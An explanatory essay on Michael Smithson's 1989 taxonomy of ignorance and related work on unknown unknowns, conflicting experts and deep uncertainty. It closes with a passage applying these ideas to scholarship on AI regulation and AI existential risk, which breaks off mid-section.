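# Michael Smithson's taxonomy of ignorance and the unknowns of AI risk

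## The 1989 taxonomy and its definition of ignorance

Michael Smithson's taxonomy of ignorance classifies the ways in which people can fail to know things. Smithson, a sociologist by training and now an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, published it in 1989 in *Ignorance and Uncertainty: Emerging Paradigms*. It is a tree with two main branches. Error covers missing knowledge and mistaken belief, while irrelevance covers whatever people ignore, by choice or because others forbid them to look. Much of the argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on things nobody yet knows, so a social science vocabulary for kinds of ignorance has some use there.

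Smithson came to the study of ignorance through mathematics, the field of his first degree. In a 2026 profile in ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, he recalled his fascination with how early twentieth-century researchers tried to ground mathematics in logic and found that they could not rule out paradoxes. He began a doctorate in sociology in the 1970s, when sociologists were studying the social construction of knowledge, the idea that what a group accepts as knowledge depends partly on its institutions, habits and interests. Smithson asked, "doesn't this mean that unknowns are also socially constructed?" That question led to the 1989 book. He later turned to statistical methods, which led to a post in ANU's psychology department, and in *The Psychology of Ignorance* (2026) he examined ignorance from a psychological perspective.

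Smithson's answer to the question was yes. In the book's opening chapter, *A Vocabulary of Ignorance* (1989), he complained that ignorance and uncertainty were still "sideshow oddities" in the human sciences. He blamed Western thought's preoccupation with knowledge that is certain, or as close to certain as possible. He said this preoccupation had also left scholars without a framework for studying ignorance seriously. Smithson (1993) later described ignorance and uncertainty as social and cultural products, and as negotiable.

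Bammer and Smithson (2008), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, compare statistics with law. Statisticians train for years in methods for quantifying uncertainty. Lawyers face no less uncertainty, but they have different customs for dealing with it, and their discipline has hardly any organised discussion of it. This supports a fairly modest version of Smithson's thesis, that social life shapes which unknowns people notice and how they handle them. It does not show that people make unknowns up, since nobody in either profession knows how a fair coin will land.

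### Ignorance from someone's viewpoint

Anyone who calls another person ignorant claims to know what that person is missing. Smithson (2010), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in Policing Serious Crime*, treated this as the main obstacle to defining the word, because a definition without a viewpoint would commit its user to knowing everything. His 1989 definition therefore includes a viewpoint: A is ignorant from B's viewpoint if A does not agree with, or show awareness of, ideas that B regards as actually or potentially valid. Smithson kept this definition in *Ignorance*, a short 2022 summary of the taxonomy.

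Suppose A is a hiker and B is a farmer who knows that a flood carried off the footbridge last week. If the hiker has never heard of the bridge, she shows no awareness of something the farmer holds to be valid. If she has an old map and is sure the bridge is still standing, she disagrees with him. From the farmer's viewpoint, she is ignorant either way. The definition therefore covers both missing knowledge, as a failure to show awareness, and false belief, as a failure to agree.

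Now suppose the hiker read this morning that volunteers put up a new bridge overnight. The farmer is now ignorant from her viewpoint, and she is still ignorant from his. The definition allows both judgments and does not settle who is right about the bridge.

A and B can also be the same person. A hiker who sees a village she cannot name is ignorant from her own viewpoint, because she assumes that the village has a name, and so that some answer is valid, but does not know it. Mistakes are harder to attribute to oneself. She can say that she was wrong about the bridge yesterday, but not that she is wrong about it now. Smithson (2019) explains in *How can we know unknown unknowns?* that a person cannot claim to believe something that she also believes is false. People therefore need somebody else to point out a present mistake.

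Philosophers usually define ignorance without reference to B. According to the book *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, some define it as a lack of knowledge and others as an absence of true belief. The hiker with the old map is ignorant on both accounts, so Smithson and the philosophers agree that someone with a false belief can be ignorant. They differ because Smithson's definition relies on B's judgement rather than on truth.

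One drawback of this definition is that a crank who thinks every physicist is ignorant is applying it correctly, from the crank's viewpoint. But it also draws attention to how people attribute ignorance to each other. *Perspective-taking and the attribution of ignorance* reports two studies in which people attributed ignorance to someone with a different outlook. Doing so treated the other outlook as needing correction and left the speaker's own unchallenged. If every claim about ignorance has to name its B, a reader can at least ask what B stands to gain.

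The 2010 chapter applies the definition both to what B thinks A should know and to what B thinks A must not know. For example, a general who classifies a file regards the public as ignorant of its contents and wants the public to stay ignorant of them.

### The tree

Smithson's 2022 summary supplies the definitions in the following list and all the examples at the tips of the branches except the one for absence.

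- Error: lacking knowledge, or holding a wrong belief. A visitor cannot find the railway station, either because she has no idea where it is or because she has the wrong idea.
  - Distortion: the belief is there, but it is wrong. The visitor is sure that the station is north of the river, and it is south.
    - Confusion: mistaking one thing for another. Someone tries to write on paper with the stylus of a tablet, taking it for a pen.
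    - Inaccuracy: misestimating something. A man believes that he has $50 in his wallet and has only $20.
  - Incompleteness: something is missing. The visitor has directions that stop halfway.
    - Absence: the information is not there at all. She has never heard the name of the street.
    - Uncertainty: the information is partial. She knows that the last train leaves late in the evening, but not exactly when.
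      - Probability: not being sure whether something is true or will happen. A juror thinks that the defendant is probably guilty.
      - Ambiguity: several distinct possibilities. A friend says that the food is "hot", which could mean its temperature, its spices or even that somebody stole it.
      - Vagueness: a range on some scale of quantity. The friend says that the meal took 30 to 40 minutes to prepare.
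- Irrelevance: ignoring something. A reader throws away the sports pages unopened.
  - Untopicality: what people feel no need or wish to know. Most of us, most of the time, can do without the distance from the Earth to the Sun.
  - Taboo: what others forbid people to know. Military secrets are an example, and so are the private affairs of a neighbour.
  - Undecidability: what nobody can determine to be true or false, even in principle. The stock case is the liar's paradox, a sentence that declares itself false.

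Within distortion, confusion is a mistake of kind and inaccuracy is a mistake of degree or bias. Bammer and Smithson classify the belief that all swans are white as inaccuracy, which makes sense if it is read as an overestimate of the share of swans that are white. They concede that the distinction does not always help. For example, intelligence analysts work hard to remove distortion from their assessments, but confusion and inaccuracy are often too closely connected in their material to separate. The same distinction applies to incompleteness, where absence is a gap in kind and uncertainty is a gap in degree.

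Smithson distinguishes "ambiguity" from "vagueness", though many people use the words interchangeably, because ambiguity involves a set of separate options and vagueness involves a range on a continuum. The 2008 paper further divides vagueness into fuzziness and non-specificity. Fuzziness is a blurred boundary. For example, an object may be dark, but there is no clear point at which darkness begins. Non-specificity is a lack of detail, as when someone "lives near Sydney", which could mean a drive of three minutes or three hours. The 2022 definition, with its range of minutes, fits non-specificity better than fuzziness.

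These distinctions correspond to different kinds of mathematics. Fuzzy set theory, which Smithson has applied in the social sciences, lets a thing belong partly to a category. A man may belong to the category of tall people to degree 0.7. Everyone may know his height to the centimetre and still not know whether to call him tall. Saying there is a 70% chance that he is tall is a different statement, which somebody might make about a man they have never seen.

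Untopicality, a form of irrelevance, depends on the matter being discussed. Bammer and Smithson's example is the price of children's toys, which is off topic when officials decide on defence policy. For taboo, they credit the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who seems to have been the first to work out how a society enforces irrelevance. Governments can enforce it by classifying information, and people can enforce it through manners. The 2008 paper adds the disputes that arise when historians reopen painful episodes in a nation's past before an audience that wants both truth and reassurance.

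Undecidability fits awkwardly under irrelevance. The 2008 paper uses the word in two senses. In the first, a matter has no determinable truth value. The standard support for this sense is the proof by Kurt Gödel and others, in the 1930s, that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic must contain statements that it can neither prove nor refute. In the second, truth is largely irrelevant: a court finds facts for the purposes of its own decision, and whether they match what happened is a separate matter. The 2022 summary includes only the first sense, but the second belongs more naturally under irrelevance, because the court sets a question aside, while a mathematician who proves that a statement is undecidable has not ignored anything. The placement is easier to defend if undecidability refers to people declaring a question unanswerable and then no longer asking it.

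### Uncertainty as a part, ignoring as a kind

Smithson's tree classifies uncertainty as a kind of ignorance, though the two can seem like different conditions because we think of an uncertain person as knowing a good deal and an ignorant person as knowing nothing. Uncertainty is one of two kinds of incompleteness, which is one of two kinds of error, which is one of the tree's two main branches. Three of the nine end points are kinds of uncertainty, and Smithson later added a fourth for sources that contradict each other. Bammer and Smithson call uncertainty one of the most manageable kinds of ignorance, which may help explain why so much scholarship is about it. They acknowledge that "ignorance" would have been a more accurate general term for their own paper, but they kept "uncertainty" because "ignorance" gives offence.

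Treating all unknowns as uncertainty, and all uncertainty as probability, can hide real differences. *Dealing with Uncertainties in Policing Serious Crime* illustrates this with a race between three greyhounds. A punter who knows nothing about the dogs gives each a probability of 1/3, using the rule that K possible outcomes each get 1/K when there is no information. A bookmaker who has studied each dog's record and found them equally good also gives each 1/3. The figures are identical, although the bookmaker knows the dogs and the punter's ignorance is close to the category of absence in Smithson's tree. If two more dogs join the race, the punter's figure drops to 1/5, even though the punter has learned nothing about the original three.

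Smithson distinguishes these two states of knowledge by letting people state a lower and an upper probability. The punter can then give every dog a range from 0 to 1, however many are running, while the bookmaker can give a range that narrows to 1/3.

Smithson counts ignoring something as a kind of ignorance. He started from a distinction some languages make between an active form, to ignore, and a passive one, to be ignorant. He linked irrelevance to the active form and error to the passive one. The two categories reflect different ways people treat something that does not fit their picture of the world. If they revise the picture to make room for it, often by admitting that they do not understand it, it goes under error. If they rule it out of consideration, it goes under irrelevance. Both responses leave something unknown, so an account of ignorance that covers only gaps and mistakes omits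 what people have agreed not to look at.

Some of this ignoring serves a purpose. In *Four things everyone should know about ignorance*, Smithson described privacy, civility and trust as arrangements for not knowing that a society requires of its members. He also described specialised knowledge as coordinated ignorance, since a surgeon can leave tax law to the accountant. The historian Robert Proctor made a related case in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), a collection on how ignorance comes about. Courts keep jurors from learning certain things because the knowledge could bias them, and any decision to study one thing is also a decision to leave another alone. The jurors are the more useful example for Smithson's purposes because the judge deliberately keeps from them information that may be true and even pertinent, so their ignorance is neither an oversight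 nor a lack of interest.

### Ignorance that nobody has noticed

An obvious objection to the definition is that it seems to rule out ignorance that nobody has noticed, because it always requires a B to attribute the ignorance. Yet there seems to have been plenty of unnoticed ignorance. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, discuss chlorofluorocarbons. When manufacturers adopted these chemicals for refrigerators, nobody had considered that they might harm the ozone layer, so it is unclear who B was.

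We are B here. The definition allows B to live later than A, so people who know about the ozone hole can look back and attribute ignorance to the engineers. Faber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call ignorance of which one is unaware "closed", and they hold that a person recognises it only afterwards, when a surprise forces the recognition or another person brings it about. B is the person's later self in the first case and the other person in the second.

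The objector can reply that the engineers were surely ignorant before B came along. Faber and colleagues themselves write that people "had been in a state of ignorance" until they recognised what the chemicals had done. The best answer from Smithson's texts is his reason for including a viewpoint, which is that any claim about ignorance is also a claim to knowledge. The definition sets out what such a claim involves and need not explain when ignorance begins. B's arrival changed what somebody was in a position to say about the engineers without changing what the engineers had known.

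That leaves the ideas nobody has noticed yet. Smithson argued in 2019 that a person cannot point to a specific idea and say they are unaware of it. They can still say that such ideas must exist, and Smithson agrees at the end of the same piece, writing that "none of us can attain complete awareness of our own ignorance". The two statements are consistent because naming a particular gap is different from saying that gaps exist. Someone who says that gaps exist takes B's role towards everybody, including themselves, and the phrase "potentially valid" leaves room for ideas that no one has had yet. This reading goes a little further than Smithson's own wording but does not contradict it.

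A philosopher who thinks of ignorance as a plain fact about a mind and the world will want more, with some justification, because ignorance that no one ever notices gets only this general mention and no specific content. This gap matters less for sorting the unknowns that people argue about, since each of those already has someone in the role of B.

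## Unknown unknowns, conflicting experts and deep uncertainty

Smithson uses the term "meta-ignorance" for not knowing that one does not know. The things someone is meta-ignorant of are unknown unknowns. The 1989 tree has no node for them, for experts who contradict each other, or for deep uncertainty, a term policy analysts use when even the basic model of a problem is in doubt.

### Awareness and kind

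The philosopher Ann Kerwin wrote about unknown unknowns before Donald Rumsfeld made them famous as US Defense Secretary. *None too solid* (1993), her article on medical ignorance, lists six kinds of ignorance: known unknowns (things people know they don't know), unknown unknowns (things they don't know they don't know), error (things they think they know but don't), tacit knowing (things they know without realizing it), taboo (forbidden knowledge) and denial (knowledge so painful that people suppress it). Smithson adapted Kerwin's account into a grid with four cells.

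| | Knowns | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known knowns: we know that we know them | Known unknowns: we know that we do not know them |
| **Unknown** | Unknown knowns: we know them without realising it | Unknown unknowns: we do not know them and do not realise it |

The grid sorts by awareness while the tree sorts by what is missing or wrong, so one kind of ignorance from the tree can appear in either cell of the grid's right-hand column. The examples below do not come from Kerwin or Smithson.

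| Node of the tree | As a known unknown | As an unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | None while the belief lasts | A cook trusts an oven thermometer that reads 20 degrees low |
| Absence | An heir knows that there is a will but has not seen it | An heir has never heard that there is a will |
| Ambiguity | A guest asks which sense of "hot" the cook means | A guest assumes that "hot" means spicy and does not think of temperature |
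| Taboo | A citizen knows that a file is secret | The file's existence is secret too |
| Undecidability | A logician has a proof that nobody can settle a statement | A mathematician spends years trying to settle it |

Inaccuracy has an empty cell in the grid because people stop believing a reading once they learn it is wrong. A cook who learns that the thermometer is wrong may still have a rough idea of the temperature, which counts as uncertainty in the tree, or no idea, which counts as absence. Noticing an unknown can therefore change its kind as well as its place in the grid.

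Kerwin's original list mixes the two ways of sorting, since it includes error and taboo, which are also kinds of ignorance in Smithson's tree. The tree has no separate category for denial. Denial seems closest to irrelevance, because the person turns away from something, but Smithson also treats it as a form of meta-ignorance. He gives the example of a man who denies that the climate is changing and whose friend thinks he is also in denial about his own ignorance of the subject.

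### Why nobody can name their own

Smithson's point that people cannot name their own current unknown unknowns follows from what the word "know" means.

Let p be any statement, and let K stand for "she knows that". She is ignorant whether p, written Ip, if she knows neither p nor its opposite. In symbols, Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p. For her, p is an unknown unknown if she is ignorant whether p but does not know that she is: Ip ∧ ¬KIp. The philosopher Kit Fine, whose *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017) examined when people can know about their own ignorance, called this Rumsfeld ignorance. Carrara, Chiffi, De Florio and colleagues (2021), in *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, set out a short proof that nobody can know of a particular p that it is in this state:

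1. Suppose that she does know it: K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp).
2. Someone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So she knows that she is ignorant whether p (KIp), and she knows that she does not know this (K¬KIp).
3. Whatever a person knows is true. So K¬KIp gives ¬KIp.
4. KIp and ¬KIp contradict each other, so the supposition was false.

Apart from ordinary logic, the proof uses only the principles in steps 2 and 3, and both are hard to reject. It applies only to one person at one time, so other people can still name her unknown unknown, and she can name it herself later.

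The proof applies to any truth that a person does not know, whether or not that truth is about ignorance. Fine had observed that Rumsfeld ignorance is one case of such a truth, as Fan (2025) notes in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*. Nobody can know both that a particular claim is true and that they do not know it. This explains why Smithson also found it odd for A to claim "I don't know that B doesn't know X", even though B is the one who doesn't know X.

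Fine also proved a stronger result, that a person cannot know that she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. This result requires the additional assumption that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. That assumption is easier to doubt, and it has an odd consequence. Fan (2023) explains in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* that all higher levels of ignorance then reduce to the second, which Fine called a black hole. The four-step proof does not use this assumption, so doubts about the assumption do not affect the point about unknown unknowns.

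The proof does not show that unknown unknowns exist. Some logics of knowledge include the principle that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Under that principle, Ip implies KIp, so unknown unknowns are impossible. The example of the cook with the bad thermometer is a good reason to reject the principle as a description of people.

People can still know that they have unknown unknowns. Suppose a contestant confidently answers 20 quiz questions, and the quizmaster truthfully tells her that one answer is wrong. She rechecks them and still feels sure of each. She now knows that there is some p about which she is unknowingly ignorant, but she doesn't know this of any particular p. Step 2 of the proof needs a particular p, so the proof doesn't apply to her case.

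### How people find them

Smithson calls the contestant's wrong answer a false conviction, which is something a person mistakenly thinks she knows. He distinguishes false convictions from things she has never thought about, because the two require different remedies.

Overconfidence helps to produce false convictions. Smithson cites 2002 work by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrate their understanding most when the subject is how something works, such as a natural process or a device. Their shallow knowledge is usually enough to get by, and hardly anyone asks them to explain it. Someone may feel sure that she understands compound interest until a friend asks her how it works. Hindsight then makes overconfidence harder to notice. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and others asked people to estimate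 the chances of coming political events and later to recall their estimates. If an event had happened, people tended to remember having thought it more likely than they had.

Smithson lists five "antidotes": humility about what one knows, consulting people with different backgrounds, stricter standards of evidence, explaining things to a novice, and accepting that some ignorance will remain. Stricter standards and explanation work best on false convictions, because they test beliefs a person already holds. Consulting other people is more promising for things that have never crossed a person's mind. But Smithson notes that we tend to choose friends who share our beliefs, and so our blind spots.

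Some unknown unknowns are links between familiar things. In the discussion under his piece, Smithson gave the example of medicines that interact badly. Researchers who test each drug by itself will miss the interaction, so he suggested extending trials to combinations that patients commonly take. He also described "sample space ignorance", which means not having a complete list of the possible outcomes. A zoologist in an unexplored valley and a programmer looking for all the bugs in complex software both know that their lists are probably incomplete, but they can't name the missing entries.

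Smithson's preliminary experiments suggest that people without preconceptions build such lists sensibly, much as biologists do when they sample species. When people had prior beliefs or stereotypes about what they would find, those overrode everything else. This is a tentative reason to consult people whose preconceptions differ.

### When experts contradict each other

The hiker with the old map and the farmer who saw the flood each thought they knew about the footbridge. A second walker who meets them both, and has no reason to trust one over the other, does not know what to believe. Smithson calls this conflictive uncertainty and considers it his main addition to the tree. It depends on who is listening, since the hiker and the farmer may have no doubts themselves.

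Experts who disagree can leave a listener with the same range of possibilities as experts who agree on an imprecise estimate. For example, two forecasters may both put the chance of rain between 30% and 50%, or one may say 30% and the other 50%. Psychologists usually call the agreed range "ambiguity", and Smithson does too in his experiments, although his taxonomy classifies a range as vagueness.

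In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) had people compare two equally believable sources that contradicted each other with the same sources agreeing on an ambiguous but equally informative message. People generally preferred the agreement, and they judged conflicting sources less credible. In the second and third studies, the preference depended on the outcome. People clearly avoided conflict when the outcome was good, but their preferences split almost evenly when it was bad. They came to prefer conflict when a bad outcome was very likely or a good one very unlikely.

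Smithson offered two explanations for the general aversion to conflicting sources. Disagreement may make people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces a listener to disagree with at least one of them, whereas a listener who hears an agreed but ambiguous message faces only the uncertainty. The third study found no effect of identifying with one of the sources. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because people rated conflicting sources as less credible whether the outcome was good or bad, but their preferences changed with the outcome. Disagreement may appeal to people when the odds are poor because it leaves some hope, although the studies did not establish this.

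*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) added two larger experiments. In the first, 470 North American adults imagined running an art gallery that had received two collections of 20 works and had room to hang only one. A pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. The pair might agree that 10 works were genuine, both be unsure and say between 8 and 12, or disagree, with one saying 8 and the other 12. Each participant made 12 comparisons, in which they chose which collection to hang and which experts to hire in future, and estimated how many works were genuine.

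Participants who saw only the totals chose the agreeing experts over the unsure ones 84% of the time and over the disagreeing ones 82% of the time. They chose the unsure experts over the disagreeing ones 65% of the time. When participants saw the verdict on every work, the three figures were 85%, 82% and 57%. People therefore distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty, but much less sharply than they distinguished either one from agreement.

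Their estimates help to explain why. When participants saw only totals, they put the number of genuine works at the midpoint 72% of the time if the experts agreed, 30% if they were unsure and 23% if they disagreed. Many who did not choose the midpoint chose the lowest figure available. This pessimism predicted only some of the preference for clear information, and the evidence did not clearly show that conflict made people more pessimistic than ambiguity did.

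In the second experiment, 556 people each compared two weather companies after seeing 12 forecasts from each. A "clear" company always predicted sun or rain, an "ambiguous" one sometimes reported that it could give no clear forecast, and a "conflicting" one sometimes reported that its models disagreed. The odds of preferring the clear company were 3.6 to 1 against the ambiguous one and 6.7 to 1 against the conflicting one. The odds of preferring the ambiguous company to the conflicting one were 4.4 to 1, and they rose to 6.5 to 1 after participants saw the actual weather. Participants still favoured the clear company then, even though it had been right only about half the time.

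These results support treating conflict as a separate kind of unknown, at least for predicting how people react. But the choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake. The 2019 experiments also asked for estimates of good outcomes (genuine paintings and sunny days), so they do not overturn the 1999 finding that aversion to conflict largely disappears when the outcome is bad. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people always dislike disagreement among experts about a danger.

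### Deep uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the model of how the main forces in a system relate, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

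A town deciding how high to build a sea wall could face all three. RAND's definition does not use Smithson's terms, so the following matches between the two are only illustrative.

- **The model.** If nobody understands how the local seabed affects storm surges, the town has a case of absence. If engineers have three possible models and no way to choose between them, that is closer to ambiguity. If each engineer insists on a different model, the council has conflictive uncertainty.
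- **The probabilities.** Smithson's probability node covers a town that does not know whether a flood will come but can say how likely it is. A deeply uncertain town cannot say how likely it is. If it can give a range, such as 1% to 10% a year, it has vagueness about a probability. If it cannot narrow the range at all, it is in the position of the punter who knew nothing about the greyhounds.
- **The values.** Some residents want to protect houses and others want to keep the beach. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about the wall.

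Disagreement over values fits the tree badly. Under Smithson's definition, each group could call the other ignorant for rejecting a ranking it regards as valid, even if neither lacks information or has any fact wrong. More research would not necessarily bring them closer. The tree may still help if some residents have not considered a consequence or have ruled it off topic, but how much the consequence matters is a separate problem.

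The phrase "do not know or cannot agree" also combines absence and conflict, which Smithson's later work separates. Absence is when a council's experts all admit that they have no idea, and conflict is when each expert is sure of a different answer. The experiments suggest that people may react differently to the two, even when both leave the same range of possibilities open.

Unknown unknowns cause another difficulty because the parties cannot discuss a possibility that none of them has noticed. Smithson notes that economists traditionally distinguish risk, where every outcome has a probability, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are vague or unknown, and that both assume a complete list of outcomes. Deep uncertainty is broader because it includes the possibility that a model's list of outcomes is wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*,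 writes that experts and decision-makers "are sure to be surprised", which asserts that unknown unknowns exist without identifying any. RAND recommends policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures and that people can adjust as they learn more. The town could build a wall with foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later. This would help with some surprises, but not with one that made a wall the wrong choice.

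### Gross's alternative to the tree

The sociologist Matthias Gross developed the main rival to Smithson's scheme. In *The unknown in process* (2007), he complained that tree-like taxonomies often neglect the connections between their branches. He wanted to show how one kind of unknown turns into another, and used large ecological design projects as examples.

Gross reserves "ignorance" for unknowns that people are aware of. As Smithson describes the scheme, this ignorance can become non-knowledge, which is specified well enough that people could in principle remove it. It can also become negative knowledge, a term Gross took from Karin Knorr-Cetina for knowledge of what we cannot know. Smithson's example is that he can never know what his father would have thought of his career, because his father died when Smithson was 11. Nescience, which is close to meta-ignorance, lies outside the scheme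 until people become aware of it. The makers of refrigerator chemicals who had never considered the ozone layer were ignorant in Smithson's sense but nescient in Gross's.

Gaudet (2015), in *Unfolding the map*, applied an extended version of the scheme to drugs containing synthetic calcitonin, a hormone used to treat bone disease. When Canada's health department approved them nearly 30 years earlier, it did not anticipate that long-term use might raise the risk of cancer. Gaudet classes this as nescience. Once a possible link came to light, scientists could investigate it, and they found that the risk differed between long-term use at higher doses and short-term use at minimal doses. Their research also raised a new question about how the drugs might cause cancer. Gaudet calls unknowns "active non-knowledge" when people take them into account and "latent non-knowledge" when people leave them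 aside. Possible links with some other cancers remained latent because nobody appears to have chosen to study them.

Smithson's tree has a label for each stage of this story. The cancer risk was first an absence and later a matter of probability, and the lack of research on other cancers is close to what he calls untopicality. But the tree cannot show that answering one question produced another, so Gross's criticism is fair on this point. Gross's scheme is also more useful for deciding whether research could remove an unknown.

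The tree shows more precisely what has gone wrong than Gross's four terms, which do not separate a false conviction from a subject that has never come up. Under Gross's terms, the cook with the bad thermometer and the heir who has never heard of the will would both count as nescient. The distinction matters because someone has to correct the cook's mistake but tell the heir that the will exists.

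## How ignorance research reached writing on AI risk

No published work appears to apply Smithson's full 1989 taxonomy to the risks of AI. Writers on those risks have mostly encountered his ideas through sociologists who responded to him. Others came to the same problems from economics or forecasting instead.

### A slow start

In ANU's *Rethinking what we think we know about ignorance* (2026), Smithson said of the book that "my work just sat there", with no citations and no sign that anybody was reading it. He said researchers in fields such as biology and environmental science began to take it up in the early 2000s.

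Smithson had some early readers. *Humankind and the Environment*, the 1992 article by Faber and colleagues, cites his book several times. *Constructing and Reconstructing Scientific Ignorance*, a 1993 article on science and journalism, opens with his suggestion that scholars should think about ignorance as well as knowledge. It compares this suggestion to art teachers' advice to look at the space around a figure.

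Faber and colleagues wanted a vocabulary for environmental surprises. They called Smithson's taxonomy "stimulating" and quoted his remark about an "ignorance explosion", in which even specialists cannot keep up with the information in their own fields. They then built their own taxonomy, which they said was not a criticism of his. They described his as dealing with ignorance in society, while theirs also covers surprises from nature and from the limits of science.

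Faber and colleagues' main example is a visit to the races. A regular racegoer has a probability in mind for each horse, which they call risk. She knows that bad weather could stop the racing but has no probability for that, which they call uncertainty. They reserve the word "ignorance" for outcomes she had never considered, such as arriving to find that the course is now a shopping mall. Smithson uses the word for all three, so a reader who moves between the two schemes has to check which meaning applies.

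Faber and colleagues also separated ignorance that research can remove from ignorance that it cannot. Chaotic systems are one source of the irreducible kind, because even a tiny error in the starting figures ruins a long forecast. Evolution is another, because it produces things that did not exist at the time of the forecast. But people can be sure that their ignorance was reducible only after research has removed it. Faber and colleagues therefore call funding such research an act of faith. Their example is nuclear waste, which people once expected to handle much like any other waste. In 1992 nobody could say whether more research would solve the problem.

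### What regulators cannot know in advance

White and Lidskog, sociologists at Örebro University in Sweden, brought ignorance research to AI regulation in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022). They take their terms from Gross and don't cite Smithson, but Gross's work links them to him indirectly. Gross developed his scheme partly in response to tree-like taxonomies, and Smithson lists Gross's article among the references in his own 2022 summary.

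White and Lidskog write about machine-learning systems already in use. Many of these rely on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Developers have to find out which patterns a network has learned by giving it new inputs and watching what it does. White and Lidskog take an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student tried to train a network to tell photographs with animals from photographs without them. The network had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which photographers often use to make an animal stand out. Anyone who looked only at its correct answers could have formed the false conviction that it was detecting animals.

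They set out three limits on what people can learn about AI:

- **Behaviour before deployment.** Nobody can find out everything about how a system will behave before people use it. Testing takes time and money, and trained networks are hard to interpret.
- **Growing non-knowledge.** Research that answers some questions also raises others, so people become aware of more that they do not know.
- **Unknown unknowns.** Some things lie outside both knowledge and non-knowledge. People may recognise a few of them afterwards, but the effects will still come as a surprise.

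A regulator can find out more about how an AI system will behave before deployment by demanding more tests. Growing non-knowledge, meaning awareness of what is not known, is often a sign of progress. The scientists who studied synthetic calcitonin, for instance, were better off once they knew that they could not explain how it might cause cancer. Unknown unknowns are harder to reduce, because a regulator cannot order a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

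White and Lidskog propose limiting the harm from unforeseen failures by putting safeguards around the places where people use AI. They also want more research on how systems fail outside the laboratory, including how quickly and severely, and how this depends on their training data and connections to other systems. They prefer studies of particular systems by people from several disciplines to general remedies such as teaching everyone about computers. They think social scientists should take part but stay independent, neither working on industry's terms nor criticising from a distance.

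They would sometimes prefer that nobody try to improve the system. Predictive policing software relies on biased data, but they add that it also conflicts with what social scientists know about effective policing. Removing the bias would therefore make it "equally ineffective for all". A regulator who asks only how to make the software fairer has already assumed that the police should use it.

The advice about safeguards is probably the most useful part of the article, but it is also the least developed. Harm from an unknown cause is fairly easy to limit when the damage has to stay in one place, as with a robot that never leaves a warehouse. But White and Lidskog describe AI as part of phones, lending and financial markets, where one failure could set off others, and they do not explain how to contain a failure there.

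At the start, they also set aside superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, because the AI that interests them is "more familiar than this".

### A charge of strategic ignorance

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied the literature on existential risk from AI, the danger that AI escapes human control and destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. White and Lidskog had left this literature out. In September 2024 the three researchers searched two large databases of academic publications and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81, and at least two of them read each paper.

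Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers in their review defined AI, how they treated time and probability, and what material and social conditions they thought a dangerous AI would need. They found that many papers measured AI against humans, and that a considerable share referred to consciousness or other inner states without showing how a machine could have them. They also found that precise probabilities for events with no precedent were widespread. One paper put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts" on the future.

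Their strongest finding is that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the material and social conditions that any advanced AI depends on, including chips, data centres, investment and a political climate that allows companies to build it. The exceptions include a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad on the physical limits to faster growth and one by D. Leggett comparing an out-of-control AI with corporations' pursuit of profit.

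Bareis and colleagues call this strategic ignorance, a term they take from the sociologist Linsey McGoey. They use it to describe leaving out whatever would complicate a prediction, including counterarguments from other disciplines. They cite neither Smithson nor Gross, although McGoey and Gross co-edited a handbook of ignorance studies. The omissions Bareis and colleagues describe would fall under irrelevance in Smithson's tree, close to untopicality. *The Rhetoric of Non-Knowledge in Popularizations of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2025), a study of two popular books on AI, quotes Smithson in passing, from a 2008 chapter.

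The review gives good evidence that the papers leave these subjects out, but much weaker evidence that anyone does so strategically. A reader can check whether a paper mentions chips, but usually can't tell from the paper why it doesn't. Bareis and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation: the field consists mostly of computer scientists and some philosophers, with few social scientists. Researchers tend to leave out subjects that their training didn't cover.

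Bareis and colleagues chose their databases to find peer-reviewed papers, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. They also cite an earlier survey which found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate the debate about AI and existential risk. Their finding therefore applies to a fairly small, formal part of the literature, and it does not show that people who worry about existential risk never think about chips or politics.

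White and Lidskog also chose to ignore something when they set superintelligence aside, though they say so and readers can allow for it. Together the two articles describe a poor division of labour, in which the sociologists who know most about institutions leave out the most extreme outcomes, and most authors who write about those outcomes leave out institutions. Bareis and colleagues would shift attention towards present conditions, and they call fears of an AI out of control "wishful-worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should give priority. That claim goes further than their evidence, because authors can neglect the conditions for a disaster that is still plausible. Judging whether it is plausible would require studying those conditions.

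### Futures made from a list

Forecasters had already tried to combine technical and social conditions in one model. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) included competition between countries, corporate safety standards and international governance alongside the abilities of AI systems. Their method addresses the same problem as ignorance research but comes from the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, who devised a way to break a complicated problem into parts and recombine them.

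They proceeded as follows:

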